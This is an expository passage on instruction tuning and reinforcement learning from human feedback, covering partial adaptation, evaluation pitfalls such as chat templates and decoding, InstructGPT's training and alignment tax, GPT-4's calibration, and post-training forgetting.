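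Longpre and colleagues found that mixing zero-shot and few-shot prompts in tuning improved scores on both. They had expected practice on one kind of prompt to lower scores on the other, especially in a model this small. Making 5% of the tuning prompts few-shot markedly improved zero-shot scores, and including at least 10% zero-shot prompts improved few-shot scores. The best results came from mixtures with anywhere between 10% and 90% few-shot prompts, so the exact proportion mattered little.

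### Undoing part of the tuning

In some models, tuning lowers few-shot accuracy. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, studied this by undoing part of the tuning. The base and tuned versions of an open model have the same parameters with different values. Subtracting one set of values from the other gives the change that tuning made, and a researcher can then add back only a fraction of it:

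*W*(λ) = *W*_base + λ (*W*_tuned − *W*_base).

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, λ = 1 gives the tuned model, and λ = 0.5 gives a model halfway between them. This method, called partial adaptation, needs no further training. İrsoy and colleagues applied it to 18 pairs of models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families, using nine values of λ in steps of one eighth. They tested every version on 21 datasets, with between one and 20 solved examples in the prompt.

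Full tuning made almost no difference on average. The mean score over the 18 pairs was 59.4 for the base versions and 59.1 for the tuned ones, and the tuned version scored higher in nine pairs and lower in the other nine. Tuning had a better effect on the newer models. It lowered Llama 2 70B's score by 3.9 points but raised Llama 3.3 70B's by one point. For Mistral 7B, it lowered the first version's score by 3.3 points and raised the third's by 1.8. Developers may have learned to avoid some of the losses.

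Partial tuning scored higher than both no tuning and full tuning in 17 of the 18 pairs. In those 17, the best value of λ was between 0.25 and 0.75. The best scores averaged 61.3 over all 18 pairs, about two points above the means for the base and fully tuned versions. Llama 3 8B scored 59.4 untuned, 58.3 fully tuned and 61.9 halfway between. İrsoy and colleagues chose λ using the same scores they report, which exaggerates the gain somewhat. Still, the peak is unlikely to have fallen in the middle for so many models by chance.

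This gain came with a loss in instruction following. İrsoy and colleagues measured the loss with AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge how often a model's replies to open-ended requests are better than GPT-4's. At the value of λ that was best for few-shot accuracy, the win rate was between 0.9 and 16.6 points lower than the fully tuned model's, and 7.6 points lower on average. Large models lost less of their instruction following when less of the tuning was undone. For Llama 2 70B, they found a value of λ that raised the few-shot score by 5.9% in relative terms while lowering the win rate by no more than 1%.

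The researchers suggest that tuning may cause the few-shot losses by making a model forget some of what it learned in pretraining, or by making it too wordy for tasks that need a short, exact answer. The prompt format could also be a cause. The prompts are plain text ending in "Answer:", without the conversation format that tuned models normally receive, so they resemble pretraining text more than tuning data. The experiment doesn't separate these three causes.

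### Base and tuned models on mathematics

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* reports much larger losses. It compares eight base models with their tuned versions, ranging from 0.6 billion parameters to a trillion for the largest, Kimi K2 from Moonshot AI. It uses pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of twenty attempts gives the right answer. The table shows the results on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems.

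| Model | Zero-shot, base | Zero-shot, tuned | Eight examples, base | Eight examples, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
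| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, the base model led in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points for Llama 3 70B. With eight examples, the base and tuned models each led in four pairs, and no base model led by more than 3.9 points. This is the opposite of the FLAN results, where the base model needed examples. The researchers conclude that tuned models depend on particular prompting patterns rather than intrinsic reasoning.

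The zero-shot scores are implausible as measures of arithmetic ability. The tuned Qwen3 0.6B scored 18 points higher than the tuned Qwen3 14B. The tuned Qwen3 8B scored 67.9% here with twenty attempts, but Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports 93.2% for it on the same problems with a different prompt and a single attempt at each.

One likely reason is that base and tuned models generated their twenty attempts differently. For a base model, the program started each reply with a different one of the most probable first tokens and then always took the most probable next token, so all twenty replies were distinct. For a tuned model, the program drew tokens at random with a "temperature" of 0.05. A temperature *T* raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescales them. At 0.05 the power is 20, so if two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the first becomes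 1.25²⁰, or about 87, times as likely as the second. A tuned model's twenty replies were therefore probably nearly identical.

Pass@20, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds, is higher when the attempts vary. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@20 is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, when the attempts are independent, but only 20% when they are identical. The base models could benefit fully from the extra attempts, but the tuned models gained little from them.

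This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the tuned models scored above 90% with eight examples at the same temperature. The required reply format may account for much of the rest. The tuned models had to return their reasoning and answer as JSON, a structured data format, and a program tried to repair malformed replies. The base models wrote freely, and a small language model then extracted the first final answer. A tuned model could therefore solve a problem but be marked wrong for putting its answer in the wrong place. If examples helped it avoid this, they would close the gap without improving its arithmetic. The study has no experiment that separates these causes and leaves a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

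Scores also depend on the program that checks the answers. On Math-500, the harder set of problems, the researchers marked the same replies with two programs. The base version of Qwen3 14B led the tuned one by 10.8 points with the first program and by 0.8 with the second. For Qwen3 8B, a lead of 12.4 points disappeared. The researchers read some of the replies and found that one program had rejected a correct fraction because the model had written it with a different typesetting command. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's gain on this test is more robust, at 38.2 points with the first program and 30.6 with the second.

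The study also used MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations. Without examples, the base versions of Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 outscored their tuned versions by 6.8 and 6.1 points, much less than on GSM8K. With one example, the leads grew to 19.1 and 14.6 points, which doesn't fit the idea that tuned models only need examples to catch up. But the MedCalc results are unreliable. The two groups again used different decoding methods, and some figures look like copying errors. The zero-shot scores of two unrelated 3-billion-parameter base models match exactly in six of seven categories, and the one-example scores of the smallest Qwen3 base model are identical to the zero-shot scores of the 8-billion-parameter one.

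The GSM8K comparison supports the more limited conclusion that large base models can solve nearly all of these problems at least once in twenty varied attempts without instruction tuning. With eight examples, the base and tuned scores differ by no more than four points in all but one pair, although the difference in decoding affects these figures too. The study provides little evidence that tuning lowers a model's zero-shot mathematical ability by 30 points.

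### Chat templates

Developers tune most current models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. The arrangement of these markers is called a chat template. A tester who gives a tuned model five examples can omit the template, put all the examples in one user message, or present each as an earlier exchange in the conversation. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from Liquid AI, describes using the last method for MMLU.

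Putting examples in the same message as the question can greatly lower a single model's score. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested 15 tuned models on the easy set of ARC, using four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the options. They applied each model's own chat template and then compared the probabilities of the answer letters. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 88.5% without examples and 67.7% with two examples in the same message as the question. The drop ranged from 10 to 51 points depending on the wording.

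When Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of the conversation, the loss disappeared. With the options in their original order, the two-shot score rose from 67% to 89%. The examples themselves therefore did not cause the loss. However, they repeated this check on only four models, all on ARC, and Falcon3 3B's score barely changed.

A loss of this kind can change which model appears better. Llama 3.2 3B led the smaller Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points without examples but trailed it by 16.6 points with two examples inside the message. Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons on four benchmarks, and 15 of them involved this Llama model.

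Verma compared several ways of running MMLU on the tuned Qwen3 14B, using 1,000 questions. Three of them gave similar results:

- 77.2% with the chat template, no examples and a written reply;
- 75.2% with the chat template, five examples and a written reply;
- 75.8% with plain text, five examples and a comparison of the answers' probabilities.

A fourth method kept the chat template but compared the probabilities of the letters at the start of the reply. The score fell to 21.1%, below chance, because the model did not reliably begin with a letter. The difference between this kind of scoring and a written reply was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 1.6 for Mistral 7B. The template and scoring method therefore have to suit each other, and a combination that works for one model family may fail for another.

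The template has a mixed effect on the accuracy of written replies. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) had models classify security threats and found that the template raised scores in some configurations and lowered them in others. The template also reduced the number of replies in the wrong format. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six tuned models on mathematics questions and left the template out because it had caused failures in an earlier set-up. That test cut off replies after 50 tokens, so a template that encourages longer explanations could lower the score without affecting the model's mathematical ability.

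### Interpreting a reported gap

To interpret a reported gap between a base model and its tuned version, a reader needs to know the number of examples in the prompt, the chat template, the decoding method and how the evaluator extracted the answers.

Giving no examples affects the score most, because a base model is then most likely to misunderstand the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives three to eight or more examples as the usual range. Even when the number is fixed, the order of the examples and the character separating them can change the score. Verma put the same five examples before 1,000 MMLU questions in five different orders, and the score of Qwen3 8B ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied the separator, and the tuned Gemma 2 9B scored 82.6% on a commonsense test with an exclamation mark and 77.6% with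 an underscore. A gap of a few points measured with only one order and one separator is therefore weak evidence about tuning.

The reader needs to know whether the tuned model received the chat template and where the examples were placed. The FLAN and T0 comparisons involved a similar choice, but giving both models the same plain-text prompt may now disadvantage the tuned model rather than the base model.

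The decoding method includes the number of attempts, the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3 8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K, and 59% of its replies were cut off. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2%. A limit that suits a base model's short answers can therefore be too low for a tuned model that explains its reasoning.

Verma extracted answers from the same set of Qwen3 8B replies to GSM8K using three rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave a score of 90.4%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. A looser search for phrases such as "the answer is" gave 54.6%, because it often picked up an intermediate result. Verma did not run this test on a base model, so the results don't show whether a given rule favors the base or the tuned model. But base and tuned models tend to write in different styles, and a rule that misreads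 one style more often will create a gap in scores even if both models solve the same number of problems.

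## Tuning on human demonstrations and preferences

The task mixtures of 2021 consisted mostly of questions with short answers that a program could check. People also want a model to draft an email or suggest names for a shop, and no answer key exists for such requests. OpenAI therefore tuned GPT-3 on replies that people had written or ranked, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared these models with GPT-3 on human preference and on benchmarks. People strongly preferred InstructGPT's replies, but it scored lower than GPT-3 on several benchmarks.

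### Three stages of training

OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, called labelers. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website, and the labelers wrote the rest. The researchers split the prompts by customer so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and the test data.

In the first stage, labelers wrote a good reply to each of 12,725 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict these demonstrations, making 16 passes over the data. The model's error on demonstrations it had not seen stopped falling after the first pass, but labelers still rated its replies higher after further passes.

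The second stage used 33,207 prompts. For each one, a labeler ranked between four and nine replies from the models, which gave between six and 36 pairs with a better and a worse reply. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that takes a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and returns a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). For a pair in which the labeler preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂, the training error was

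−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The difference between two replies' rewards therefore predicts how likely a labeler is to prefer one over the other. If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the first reply is 50%. If the first reply's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted the preferred reply 72.4% of the time for labelers whose rankings they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for other labelers. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

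The third stage needed no new human work. The language model wrote 256,000 replies to 31,144 customer prompts, or about eight for each prompt. The reward model scored the replies, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

### The objective and its three terms

In the third stage, the algorithm maximized

E[*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π_RL(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*))] + γ E[log π_RL(*z*)].

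Here π_RL is the model being trained and π_SFT is a fixed copy of the supervised model it started from. The first average is over customer prompts *x* and the model's replies *y*. The second is over passages *z* from GPT-3's pretraining data.

The reward, *r*, is higher for replies that labelers would probably rank highly. Training on *r* alone would be risky because the reward model only approximates the labelers' rankings. With enough training, the language model would learn to produce replies that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

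The β term limits this by penalizing replies that have become much more probable than they were under the supervised model. Suppose a reply has 50 tokens and training has made each of them 1.5 times as likely. The logarithm of the ratio between the reply's new and old probabilities is 50 × 0.405, or about 20, so with OpenAI's β of 0.02 the penalty is 0.4. The change is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than 0.4. Ouyang and colleagues got poor human ratings both with β at 0, which removes the penalty, and with β at 2, which keeps the model very close to the supervised one.

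The γ term repeats the pretraining objective, which rewards the model for giving high probability to ordinary text. The researchers added it after early versions scored lower on benchmarks. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every reply. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained with this term, but the researchers also trained versions without it, so its effect can be measured.

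### What labelers preferred

Labelers preferred replies from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. The prompts came from customers who had contributed no training data.

Since GPT-3 is a base model, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix that would make it follow instructions when added to every prompt. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with the better prefix. By the formula above, a win rate of 85% corresponds to a reward difference of 1.7, and 71% to 0.9, so an hour's work on the prompt closed about half of the gap.

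The preference stages also improved InstructGPT, which won 73% of comparisons with a GPT-3 tuned on demonstrations alone. On tasks where the reply should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing a document, labelers found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's replies and 41% of GPT-3's.

In the most quoted result, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The general ranking of the models was the same with a second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, and on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. However, the second group came from the same contracting companies as the first, and all the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

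Ouyang and colleagues also tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 mixtures. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79%. When labelers rated replies to customers' prompts on a seven-point scale, the FLAN and T0 versions scored higher than plain GPT-3, about the same as GPT-3 with the prompt prefix, and lower than the version tuned on 12,725 demonstrations.

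The likely reason is that customers mostly asked for help with writing and brainstorming, which made up 45.6% and 11.2% of the prompts. Classification and question answering, which dominate the academic mixtures because programs can score them easily, accounted for about 18%. The researchers add that research datasets rarely contain inputs as varied as those of real users.

The comparison favors InstructGPT, which was trained on prompts from the same source as the test prompts and on rankings by people who applied criteria similar to the test's. The paper doesn't include the reverse comparison, on benchmarks, because its table of scores leaves out the FLAN and T0 versions.

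### Losses on benchmarks

The next table gives benchmark scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD v2 and DROP contain questions about a passage and are scored by how much the words of the reply overlap with those of the right answer. French–English translation is scored with BLEU. RTE is the inference test from the T0 experiments. The TruthfulQA score is the share of replies that are both true and informative.

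| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning, no pretraining term | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
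| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, few-shot | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| TruthfulQA, six solved examples | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Without the pretraining term, reinforcement learning lowered scores on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and translation by as much as 21 points. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax, meaning that training a model to behave as its users intend makes it worse at something else they may want. They worried that a company might choose the less aligned model for its higher scores.

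The pretraining term recovered much of the lost performance. HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's, and few-shot SQuAD scores returned to GPT-3's level. Zero-shot SQuAD scores remained four points below GPT-3's, and translation scores remained three to five points below. The largest remaining loss was 12 points on zero-shot DROP, which shrank to two points when the prompt contained solved examples.

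That last pattern suggests that some of the tax comes from style. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies "It was people aged 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its seven words match, so its overlap score is 0.6 instead of 1. Solved examples show the model that the answer should be short. But style can't explain all of the tax, because HellaSwag compares the probabilities of fixed continuations, which wordiness doesn't affect, and the translation loss remained after 15 examples.

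Training on the demonstrations also lowered several scores before any reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs started from a different supervised model from the one in the table. It was trained for only two passes over the demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in, so the table's columns don't show successive stages of one model.

A simpler fix would be to raise β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with values of up to 2, a hundred times the usual one. The reward fell sharply, and SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered. Measuring the drift from GPT-3 instead of the supervised model gave similar results. But a γ of 20 or more restored both scores with little loss of reward, probably because the β penalty applies only to replies to customer prompts, while the pretraining passages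 train the model on other kinds of text. Even with the pretraining term, the small model's SQuAD and DROP scores fell from slightly above GPT-3's to slightly below them when the length of training was doubled.

### The gain on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. After six solved examples, InstructGPT gave a true and informative answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 25.1% for GPT-3. This was the largest gain in the benchmark results. It came from the preference stages, since the version tuned on demonstrations alone scored 27.1%.

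The size of the gain depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, the scores were 31.5% for InstructGPT and 24.2% for GPT-3, a gap of seven points instead of 44. Declining to comment counts as true but uninformative, so a model can lose marks for following this instruction.

With the additional instruction, the version without the pretraining term scored 58.8%, almost twice InstructGPT's score. Pretraining text contains the misconceptions being tested, which may be why the term lowered this score even though it restored reading and translation scores.

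### When preference and benchmark scores disagree

Labelers much preferred GPT-3's outputs after reinforcement learning without the pretraining term, but its few-shot SQuAD score fell by 18 points. Adding the term restored the 18 points and hardly changed the labelers' preferences, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

The gap is even wider between models of different sizes. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the large GPT-3, but it scored only 55.9% on few-shot HellaSwag against the large model's 79.1%, and 27.7 against 39.9 in translation. The large model had learned far more from pretraining, but its untuned replies often failed to answer the request. Labelers judge the reply they get, whereas a few-shot benchmark with a fixed answer format comes closer to measuring what a model can do once the task is clear.

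Preferences can also reward habits that have little to do with ability. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. They suspect they contributed to this by telling labelers to value humility about uncertain matters.

### The cost of tuning

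Ouyang and colleagues measure computation in petaflop/s-days. One such unit is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Training run, 175 billion parameters | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised tuning on demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning with the pretraining term | 60 | 1.6% |

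These figures leave out the labelers' pay, although the researchers say that data collection and all training runs together cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3. They conclude that tuning did more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in model size. This holds when the measure is labelers' preferences, but the same 1.6% of extra computation made the model worse at French translation.

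### GPT-4 before and after human feedback

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made a similar comparison for a much stronger model. On the multiple-choice parts of a range of professional and academic exams, the base model averaged 73.7%, and the model averaged 74.0% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The same training raised the score on TruthfulQA.

The unchanged average fits the idea that human feedback mainly changes how a model replies, since multiple-choice exams leave little room for style. İrsoy and colleagues later found that tuning also made almost no difference to average few-shot accuracy across 18 pairs of models. But scores on single exams moved by up to about 13 points in either direction. Chance could explain some of this movement, since 13 points on a 50-question exam is six or seven questions. The average can't show how much was chance and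 how much was real gains and losses that cancelled out.

Human feedback had a clearer effect on GPT-4's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, then among the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are right. A common measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

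calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* the total. On a part of MMLU, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.007 before human feedback and 0.074 after it. Confidence and accuracy had been less than one point apart on average, and afterwards they were more than seven points apart.

The training objective gives a reason to expect this. Leaving out the pretraining term, the model that maximizes it is

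π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_SFT(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β).

Suppose the supervised model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the first earns a reward just 0.1 higher. The reward model then predicts that labelers would be almost evenly divided, 52.5% to 47.5%. But at the optimum of the training objective, with InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds in favor of the first answer rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability from 70% to 99.7%. If such answers are right 70% of the time, accuracy has not changed, but the model is now far too confident. Actual training stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction.

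InstructGPT shows signs of the same sharpening. Ouyang and colleagues gave their models 120 pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic who had completed a repair, and measured how evenly each model divided probability between the two. GPT-3's average entropy was 0.735 bits, equivalent to a split of about 79 to 21. Tuning on demonstrations lowered it to 0.503 bits, or about 89 to 11, although neither sentence is more correct than the other. Reinforcement learning gave 0.618 bits without the pretraining term and 0.737 with it, nearly the same as GPT-3.

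Mixing in pretraining text may therefore protect calibration as well as benchmark scores, though these sentence pairs have no right answers and so measure only confidence. The GPT-4 result is more direct evidence, but it covers one model from 2023, and post-training has changed too much since then for it to show how well calibrated current models are.

### Forgetting, question by question

Averages like GPT-4's can hide losses because one new right answer cancels one new wrong one. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the two separately for almost 30 pairs of models before and after a stage of training. They define forgetting as the share of questions that a model answered correctly before and incorrectly after, and they call the opposite change backward transfer. The change in accuracy is backward transfer minus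 forgetting.

On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses produce some of these changes. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among *k* options, and subtract the expected effect of guessing from both counts:

adjusted forgetting = forgetting − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) / (*k* − 1),

where *a* is the accuracy before training and *b* the accuracy after it. Take a four-option test on which a model scores 70% both times, while 12% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. The correction is 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 3%, which leaves losses of 9% and gains of 9% behind an unchanged score.

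The table gives their results for instruction tuning of two models, as percentages of questions after the correction.

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B, lost | Llama 3.1 8B, gained | Qwen2.5 32B, lost | Qwen2.5 32B, gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
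| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.3 | 19.3 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Mathematics, written answers | 1.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 18.6 |
| Total | 10.8 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B had losses and gains of about 11% each, for a net change of 0.6 points. Larger models lost somewhat less. In the Qwen2.5 family, total forgetting fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion.

The culture category consists of only two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so its high figures don't necessarily show a loss of general knowledge. The knowledge category includes a test of counting objects, so it doesn't measure only factual knowledge. Liberal arts, with 19 MMLU subjects such as history, law and geography, is a broader measure of factual knowledge. In that category, the two models lost 7.6% and 5.3% and gained about as much.

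Differences in prompting complicate the comparison further. The base models received solved examples, while the tuned models received only an instruction to reason step by step. A sports question that asks whether a sentence is plausible is easier to interpret after a few examples, so some of the forgetting may be due to the tuned models not having any. On MMLU, the base models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which probably inflates the gains in mathematics. Harmon and colleagues caution that a model may still know an answer it no longer gives, and that gains often reflect better access to existing knowledge.

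Random variation is another possible source of error, since the models sampled their replies at a temperature of 0.6. A model with a 70% chance of answering a question correctly would go from right to wrong between two runs 21% of the time even without training, and the correction for guessing removes only part of that. Harmon and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only questions on which two runs agreed, and the pattern held. Their pair for Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that further training had hardly changed, also provides a rough check, with losses of 1.3% and gains of 1.4%. The noise seems to be small for a strong model, though it may be larger for weaker models that answer less consistently.

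### What makes forgetting worse

The breadth of the training data seems to matter more than the training method. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between reasoning models trained on worked solutions and those trained with reinforcement learning. Models trained on mathematics or code alone lost much more than models trained on a mixture. These models differ in many other ways, but one comparison is fairly well matched. OpenMath2, which specializes in mathematics, has the same starting scores in their tables as the Llama 3.1 8B base model. It lost 28.8% and gained 4.2%, while Meta's general instruction-tuned model lost 10.8% and gained 11.4%. A reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from the same base lost 9.3% and gained 15.4%.

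Some of the loss in specialized models comes from how they format their answers, not from lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues read individual replies and found that some code models answered with a number when the question asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a program. When they used a second language model instead of a search pattern to extract the answers, the worst results improved, but the general trends stayed the same.

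They also tried to reverse forgetting by averaging a model's parameters with those of its earlier version, much as İrsoy and colleagues did with partial adaptation. This failed in two of three cases, possibly because training had changed the parameters too much. In the two failures, the length of the change was 20% and 87% of the length of the original parameter vector, and one of the averaged models repeated words and number sequences without reaching an answer. In the third case the change was 1.8%, and averaging slightly improved the overall score. Partial adaptation may have worked in 17 of 18 pairs because ordinary instruction tuning changes the parameters only slightly. If so, averaging can reverse some of the losses from light tuning, but with heavy specialized training, developers would have to prevent the losses during training, as OpenAI did with its pretraining term.

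## New ability, easier access or learned answer format

Instruction tuning can raise a score in three ways. The model may have learned a new skill, such as a method of solving equations that the base model lacked. Tuning may have made an existing skill easier to use, so that a plain request is enough where the base model needed solved examples. Or the model may have learned only the expected form of answer, such as one word from a list. A single gain can combine all three, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes.

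### What each explanation predicts

| Tuning mainly provides | A base model with a good prompt | Instructions in new wording | Tasks unlike the tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new skill | Stays well behind | Cost little | Improve if they need the same skill |
| Easier access to an existing skill | Nearly catches up | Cost little, if the model learned to interpret instructions in general | Improve if the base model has the skill |
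| The expected form of answer | Catches up once the form is clear | Cost points if they make the form less clear | Improve if the answers take a familiar form |

Comparing a tuned model with a well-prompted base model can show whether tuning added a skill. It can't show whether tuning made an existing skill easier to access or only taught the answer format, because the solved examples in the base model's prompt do both. Changing the instructions helps distinguish these two effects, since the scores of a model that has learned only the format should change little when the rest of the instruction is altered.

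### Stripped and misleading instructions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) removed most of the content from the instructions used in tuning. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 English tasks from Super-Natural Instructions and tested it on 119 others. Each task has a human-written definition, which they cut down to the list of permitted answers for classification tasks and deleted for tasks that require writing. The resulting models scored almost as well as models tuned on the full definitions.

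In a second experiment, they kept the definitions but gave each task a misleading solved example, whose answer was the right kind but had the wrong content. With up to 50 training examples per task, this made almost no difference. With 200, the models that had seen correct solved examples did slightly better.

Kung and Peng also calculated that a program picking at random among the permitted answers would get 42.6% of the classification questions right. The untuned T5 scored 12.8%, and tuning it on a single example per task raised this to 43%. Tuning also raised the share of valid replies (those that gave a permitted answer) from 27% to 97%. Dividing each score by the corresponding share shows that the untuned model was right in about 47% of its valid replies and the tuned one in about 44%. Nearly all of the 30-point gain therefore appears to have come from learning the form of answer, although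 the untuned model may have given valid replies mainly on easier tasks.

With more tuning (200 examples per task), T5 reached 52%, nine points above guessing. Meta's LLaMA 7B, a larger base model, rose from 4.4% to 59.2%. Guessing among valid answers would account for 38 points of that gain, but the remaining 17 or so need another explanation.

An instruction-tuned model can also score below its ability because it answers in the wrong format. On the same questions, T0 scored 34.0%, below random guessing, because only 65% of its replies were permitted answers. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to those answers, it scored 51.3%.

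The two solved examples in the prompts weaken the evidence from the result with stripped definitions, because a model can often work out the task from them. FLAN, tested without examples, scored at least eight points lower on average when its tuning left out the instructions. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on general requests, also used the definitions. Without them, its word-overlap score on writing tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, while its classification score fell by only 3.4 points. Instructions matter more when a model can't infer most of the task from the list of permitted answers.

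### Instructions in unfamiliar wording

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, measured how much tuned models depend on wordings they have already seen. They recruited 36 graduate students who worked on language processing to write new instructions for MMLU and 14 BIG-bench tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the new instructions replaced ones from each model's tuning data.

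| Model | MMLU | Question answering | Yes or no | Several categories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| T0++ 11B | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |

The paper's text reports an average loss of more than five points, but the five averages in its table have a mean of 3.8. Either loss is small compared with gains such as T0's 29 points on RTE. Most of what these models learned from tuning therefore survived a change of wording, which a purely format-based explanation would not predict.

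The largest losses were on classification tasks, where the form of the answer matters most. MMLU scores hardly changed, probably because the new instructions for it resembled the old ones. Sun and colleagues compared the model's internal representations and found that new MMLU instructions were closer to familiar ones than new BIG-bench instructions were.

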